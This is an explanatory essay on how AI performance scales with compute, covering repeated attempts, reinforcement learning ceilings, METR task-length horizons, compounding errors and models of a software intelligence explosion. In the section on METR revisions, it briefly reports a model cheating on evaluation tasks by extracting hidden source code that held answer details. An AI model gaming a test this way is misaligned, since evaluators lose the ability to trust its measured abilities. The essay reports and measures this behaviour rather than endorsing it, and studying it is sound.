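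It may therefore be better to forecast from the distribution of difficulties than from the average. In simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit. It is still weak on the hardest problems, because after a thousand failures nobody can tell whether the chance of success is one in ten thousand or zero. The forecast then depends on the assumed shape of the tail. As Fogelson and colleagues note, benchmark designers seldom choose the mix of difficulties deliberately, so the exponent depends partly on which problems happened to be included.

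Repeated attempts also improve the returns to pre-training. For the Pythia experiments on school mathematics, the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted imply that halving the part of $-\ln(\text{pass rate})$ above the floor takes about 300 times as much training compute with one attempt, but only about 6 times as much with 10,000 attempts.

### Longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company published a chart showing o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rising in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used for reasoning. Such charts can be highly misleading, according to the summary of Ord's essay on them in the discussion by Tremlett and Ord. Steps that look equal on the compute axis each take ten times as much compute as the one before.

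Such a straight line could arise in the same way as the last column of the table. If problems that need 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of reasoning are equally common, each tenfold increase in length lets the model solve equally many more of them. The slope then depends on both the test and the model. The line has to flatten when no unsolved problems are left, and it will flatten earlier if the remaining ones need something other than more tokens. Fogelson and colleagues describe the usual pattern in published studies as steady improvement over a substantial range, followed by diminishing returns.

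One long chain of reasoning has an advantage over many short attempts because the model can build on earlier steps and correct its mistakes. But the model has to learn to do this. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small chess-playing language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models learned to give only the solution to a puzzle, while others learned to write out a tree of possible continuations first and then choose one.

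Training on solutions alone improved first-attempt success at every model size. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models did better if they had learned to write out the tree, especially on harder puzzles. Reasoning apparently helped them find a wider range of correct solutions.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each practice problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With the usual methods, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. Progress on hard problems can therefore be slow until the model starts to solve them more often.

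Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve described the pass rate $R$ well:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before this training, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half of the possible gain. $B$ sets the steepness. For their recommended method it was about 2, which implies the following:

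| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

If $s$ is the share already gained, the elasticity of the gain is $B(1-s)$. With a $B$ of 2, it stays above 1 until the halfway point, so reinforcement learning has increasing returns at first and a plateau later. The evidence is better for the plateau than for the early increasing returns, because Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Including those hours made the fits less stable.

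The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. These results came from new problems in the same collection as the training problems, and are easier to forecast than results on a different kind of task.

The ceiling depended on how the model was trained. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing small numerical differences between the programs that generated the answers and those that trained the model. Someone who saw only the first curve might have mistaken the effect of these differences for a limit of the model's ability.

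Changing the training objective also raised the ceiling, and so did using larger batches of problems and raising the limit per answer from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first, so a short comparison would have made smaller batches and shorter answers look better. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards and keep all the processors busy, mainly affected the speed of progress.

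The division is less clear than this suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one method, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped the larger one. A good method can apparently make up for one poor choice, and the effect of a change may depend heavily on the rest of the set-up.

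The number of attempts per practice problem also affects where the curve flattens. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divided compute into problems per batch, attempts per problem and rounds of training. With 32 problems per batch, a few attempts per problem brought fast gains and an early plateau, while more attempts kept improving the model for longer. The researchers tried up to 2,048 attempts but found no improvement beyond 512. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but they kept the total batch the same size by using fewer problems when they used more attempts. In the newer study, extra attempts also enlarged the batch, which may account for part of the benefit.

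### What a short training run can predict

Because many runs end before the curve bends, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the early part, where each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds a fixed amount to the pass rate. That amount grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. They saw the same tendency in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

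The best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning also changed as budgets grew. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Reinforcement learning became more useful than further pre-training once the model was stronger.

Early training results may not show whether later progress will follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fitted very well, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Forecasting even this far ahead required a different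 formula for each run, although both had started from the same model. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

### New abilities or fewer attempts

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to use a solution it could already find, or help it solve problems it would otherwise almost never solve. Comparing success rates on the first attempt and over many attempts helps to distinguish these effects.

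In the larger chess models, success on the first attempt kept rising with more compute, while success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat. For these models, reinforcement learning had mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to succeed. That can be very useful, because a user may now need one attempt instead of several.

Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics often raised first-attempt success but lowered success within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, both rates rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts.

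They also compared the strategies in the model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may already have used these strategies occasionally, because a strategy used once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 16 answers 85 per cent of the time.

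Shen and colleagues examined individual moves and found that on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. Training can therefore have both effects, and their balance depends on how hard the problems are.

### When an agent keeps refining the same plan

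AI agents can now carry out this kind of training themselves. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 records of agents trying to improve a small language model within ten hours. The agents usually completed the work but rarely changed strategy. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive training runs involved a change, such as switching from imitating worked examples to reinforcement learning.

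In a controlled experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received a journal for recording its results, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose problems. It used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the plain version and did better. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model it trained scored 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the plain version's model. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the extra tokens, because the agent also had the journal, library and second agent.

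About 90 per cent of the improvement on GSM8K came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. These figures don't match if the improvement is measured from the untrained model's 11 per cent, because a tenth of that rise would be nearly 7 points. The 90 per cent is therefore either rough or counted from a later start. Lim and colleagues call these gains front-loaded. A logarithmic curve that begins at a thousandth of the final budget also makes 90 per cent of its rise in the first half, so front-loading alone doesn't show a plateau.

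On AIME, the agent used roughly 14 million extra tokens to adjust its original plan and got one more answer right, which was within the normal variation between runs. Across the experiments, it adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions for carrying out the plan better and none of the 21 for changing it.

Lim and colleagues then restarted runs partway through and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative. With the same remaining budget, it did better on all three tests, by up to 17 points on GSM8K. When they only asked it to reconsider, it kept its plan every time. The plateau therefore came at least partly from how the agent used its compute.

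The researchers chose both the moment and the alternative, and they used one small base model with three runs per setting. They left out newer agents because those agents' results varied too much or their training had included test questions. A newer agent might change its plan more readily.

### How much room is left

Ord expects limited further growth in both reinforcement learning and inference compute. In February 2026 he thought reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The first increase would raise total training compute much less than the second. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Raising that to 100 per cent would multiply reinforcement learning compute by 27 but less than double the total.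 Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, he adds that reinforcement learning works only for abilities whose results a computer can check and which companies care enough about to train. Benchmarks tend to measure these same abilities, so they may exaggerate progress in other abilities. He expects inference to be limited by how much computing companies can supply and how much customers can pay. He thinks developers will divide compute according to how much they gain from each doubling, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference.

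The studies of reinforcement learning partly support him, because they find ceilings on performance. But most of these ceilings apply to a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems, and developers can change both. His argument from cost is harder to answer, since it holds even if performance keeps improving.

The cost matters less if it doesn't last long. Fogelson and colleagues note that even a developer with a fixed budget can afford more tokens each year as hardware and software improve. If the tokens available per dollar doubled every year, then in about ten years a result that now takes a thousand attempts would cost as much as a single attempt does today. If they grew tenfold a year, it would take three years. Reinforcement learning can shorten the wait by training the model to succeed on its first attempt, much as extra training replaced search in Hex.

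Ord could still be right about the most advanced systems. Each new ability might be expensive at first even as older ones get cheaper, so people who want the newest ability would always pay a lot for it. He also warns that a benchmark that ignores cost may barely show the problem, because scores can keep rising as long as someone pays for more inference.

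## The length of task an AI system can complete

The tasks that an AI system might complete have no maximum length, unlike test scores, which can't rise above 100 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. The first checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so better models eventually make little difference. The second wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and keeps benefiting from better models.

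The length of task that the best models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and since about 2023 it has probably grown faster than the compute used to train them. It is therefore the most cited possible example of increasing returns to compute in AI. But algorithms and training methods improved over the same years, so the trend alone can't show how much of the growth came from compute.

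### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

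The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. For most of them, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the rest it relied mainly on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR (2026), a post on the effect of modelling assumptions, is equivalent to

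$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $t$ the human time, $h$ the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. The 80 per cent horizon is then $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it is a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon.

Individual tasks near a model's horizon can have success rates far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

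### Revisions and new models

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table gives 50 per cent horizons in minutes.

| Model | Released | First suite | Enlarged suite | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
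| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 | 318 to 3,960 |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days on either suite. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024 it was 109 and 89. Older models did worse on the new suite than on the old one and newer models did better, so the choice of tasks affects the trend as well as each model's measured horizon.

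In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Only the last row of the table includes this correction. The confidence interval in that row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and is wide because the suite has few tasks that are hard enough for the model. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

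In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

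METR's new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the new tasks make them hard to compare with those in the table.

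The results were worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

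### How much the measurements depend on the method

The March post shows how sensitive the longest horizons are to scoring and the choice of curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross the 50 per cent line at a longer task. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

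A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. Excluding the tasks METR has made public lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic, which develops the model, told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction lowers these horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

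All these errors are small compared with the roughly 200-fold growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but they matter more for judging whether growth has sped up in the last year or two.

### Why a small gain in accuracy can lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how slow progress on single steps can produce fast growth in task length. Suppose that a task consists of $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and any failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

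$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.693}{\varepsilon}$$

| Errors per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it complete tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, that gain of 0.9 percentage points would look like a plateau.

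The contrast comes from measuring single steps by accuracy. The model's error rate on those steps has also improved tenfold, and the length of task it can complete grows in proportion. Working out the returns to compute from the formula therefore requires knowing how much compute it takes to reduce the errors.

### Whether the returns to compute increase

If the error per step falls with training compute as the reducible loss does, with an exponent of about 0.154, then task length grows as $C^{0.154}$, and doubling it takes 90 times the compute. This elasticity is far below 1, so the mechanism that Sinha and colleagues describe doesn't by itself produce increasing returns. Like any power law, it can still produce exponential growth over time if compute grows exponentially.

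The observed growth was much faster than this. At an exponent of 0.154, the 200-fold increase between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have required about $10^{15}$ times the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold a year, training compute would have grown only about a hundredfold between the two models.

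An apparent elasticity can be calculated directly from the two growth rates:

$$\text{apparent elasticity} = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of the horizon})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of compute})}$$

The fourth column of the next table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. The last column also includes Epoch AI's estimate, cited by Ord, that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

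| Doubling time of the horizon | Trend | Growth per year | Apparent elasticity, training compute | Apparent elasticity, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 3.6 times | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 6.9 times | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 months | Rounded figure in news reports | 8 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3.6 months | Reported in November 2026 | 10 times | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |

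The fourth column seems to show returns changing from diminishing to increasing, but it attributes the effects of all other improvements to compute. In the last column, only the fastest trend stays above 1, and METR calculated that trend from few models, before its correction in March. The elasticity of 1.2 for the 131-day trend is also uncertain, because the trend's confidence interval extends to 161 days, which would give an elasticity just under 1.

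Effective compute doesn't capture every improvement either. Since 2024, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which improves the skills that METR tests, and newer models also use more compute while working on a task. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) indicates slower growth than the 89-day figure, but the two are based on different tasks.

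Whitfill and colleagues test this more directly by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family have nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

The horizon roughly followed a power law over four orders of magnitude of compute, with an elasticity of about 0.45. Doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute, which is far less than the 90-fold increase implied by the pre-training exponent, but returns still diminish. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, even after a correction for how each developer had balanced model size against training text. The sample includes only two model families, and both lack the training in long reasoning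 that newer models have, so the elasticity could be different today.

The same researchers found that OpenAI's total research compute and the horizons of its models grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which gives an apparent elasticity of about 1. In their model, developers use compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which explains why the elasticity is 0.45 for training but much higher for research as a whole. However, the model assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress.

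### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The step formula assumes that a model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without reasoning first.

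All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, it would have made mistakes on at least 4.5 per cent of turns, including the first, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. When some were wrong, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes. Wrong earlier answers didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, possibly because they calculated each new answer without referring to their old ones.

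Larger models completed more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. This evidence is limited because each model family had at most four sizes, and Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law.

In another experiment, researchers gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make a mistake on about 0.01 per cent of words and Gemini on 0.19 per cent. A test with one word per question would need many thousands of questions to measure that difference well.

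An ordinary program can add these numbers without any mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In that work, an agent can also run tests and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share $r$ of them, the length of task it can complete depends on the rate of unrepaired mistakes, $\varepsilon(1-r)$. An agent that repairs 90 per cent of its mistakes can therefore complete tasks ten times as long as an equally accurate agent that repairs none. Better checking may explain part of the growth in horizons that the pre-training exponent can't.

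### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The step formula also implies a constant failure rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted METR's early data well if the rate applied to each minute a human would need for the task. Under this model, each AI agent has a half-life. It completes half the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long.

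With a constant rate, the 50 per cent horizon is always 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fitted curve gives about 12 hours and a little over one hour, a ratio of around ten. Hamilton (2026) had already doubted that the rate was constant, because failure rates in many other fields change over time. He tried a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

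$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A $k$ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a $k$ below 1 means the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The best models mostly had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people who attempted the same tasks had a $k$ of about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but their $k$ was no closer to the human value.

In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The next table shows how much difference $k$ makes for an agent or person with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours.

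| $k$ | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI value, according to Ord) | 37 seconds | 1.8 hours | 20% |
| 0.37 (human value) | 0.5 seconds | 34 minutes | 31% |

A lower $k$ means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. Skilled people can reliably do tasks longer than the half-second in the last row, so the curve is not trustworthy that far from the data. METR's own curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that METR's gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. So nobody knows how long a task an AI system can complete with 99 per cent reliability, which much useful work requires.

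A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. METR's scores record whether an attempt succeeded, but not when it went wrong. If some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard, the average success rate falls more slowly than it would on any one task with a constant failure rate, as it does with repeated attempts at a mixed set of problems. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that these differences are large. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in these data.

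The returns to compute depend on $k$ too. Suppose extra compute reduces the risk of failure by the same factor at every task length. Halving the risk then multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/k}$, which is 2 if the failure rate is constant and about 3.2 if $k$ is 0.6. With the pre-training exponent, doubling the horizon would take about 15 times the compute if $k$ is 0.6, compared with 90 times for a constant rate. This is closer to the results for Llama and Qwen, but the elasticity is still only about 0.26.

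### Human time as the unit

METR uses the times of skilled people who have little knowledge of the particular project, like new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code can be much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. The figures for March were 23 and 13 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon on this work was therefore probably below four hours, while reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks at a working week.

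The rate of growth was more similar. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If METR's type of curve applies, the four percentages imply that this length doubled roughly every two and a half to five months. This estimate is crude, partly because researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks in October.

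The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied. Horizons at success rates near 50 per cent could still have grown quickly, because OpenAI's success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, and a more gradual fall makes the 80 per cent horizon shorter relative to the 50 per cent horizon.

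Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Naam mentions an estimate that experts who know the field may need only a tenth of the time METR records, which would reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. If the ratio between these two times is constant, it changes the level of the horizon but not its elasticity. If the ratio is growing, as Naam argues, the returns to compute on real research work are lower than METR's tasks suggest.

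## AI research and the feedback from better AI

In AI research, a better system can help build its successor, whereas factoring one large number doesn't help with factoring the next. Returns could therefore increase even if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because more researchers, or better ones, would be looking for it. Progress that kept accelerating this way without additional chips would be what researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

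### The feedback model

Let $S$ be the level of software, measured by how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let $R$ be research effort. In a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

up to a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives the growth rate, $S^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$, so if $\beta$ is 1 and effort stays constant, growth halves each time software doubles.

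If AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $S$ and the growth rate becomes $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. This ratio has the same role as $k$ in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both cases with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the fading case (a ratio of 0.63) and 1.5 times as many in the accelerating case (a ratio of 1.7). The table continues the example to five doublings.

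| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The five doublings take 26 months in the first case and six months in the second. In the second, the formula gives infinite progress after eight months, but in practice the ratio would have to fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips. Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. It expects the first systems that can automate AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

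Progress can also be fast while it is slowing. With a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Evidence that the ratio exceeds 1

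Researchers can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the period when people did nearly all the work. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several later ones.

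| Field | Estimated ratio | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | – |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but the highest is also the weakest. It is the annual improvement of the median family of algorithms on very large problems (28 per cent) divided by the annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (7 per cent). Few programmers invent algorithms, so growth in these jobs and degrees may have little to do with the effort that went into improving algorithms.

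Forethought raised its estimate for two reasons. Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as better prompting and faster processing, which might double the ratio. Software progress also gives AI systems new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which might double it again. Both factors of two are judgements rather than measurements. Forethought's best guess was a ratio between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

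The cut is necessary because computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. If some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

### Compute as a bottleneck on research

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, $\sigma$. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, and a company adjusts its purchases to get the same research at the lowest cost, $\sigma$ is the percentage by which its ratio of compute to labour rises. The usual formula for research effort from compute $K$ and labour $L$ is

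$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The next table keeps compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and shows how much research effort grows as labour increases.

| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
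| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ in two ways from the same 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated compute itself as the input, $\sigma$ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. It fell to −0.10, not statistically different from zero, when the input was the number of experiments at the size of the company's largest models, so extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

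The two answers conflict because a unit of compute became cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and the largest models grow to need eight times as much compute. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much as before. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it has shifted spending towards something that became cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But the same shift also puts more of its budget into experiments, which became more expensive, and buyers do that only when they can't easily replace something.

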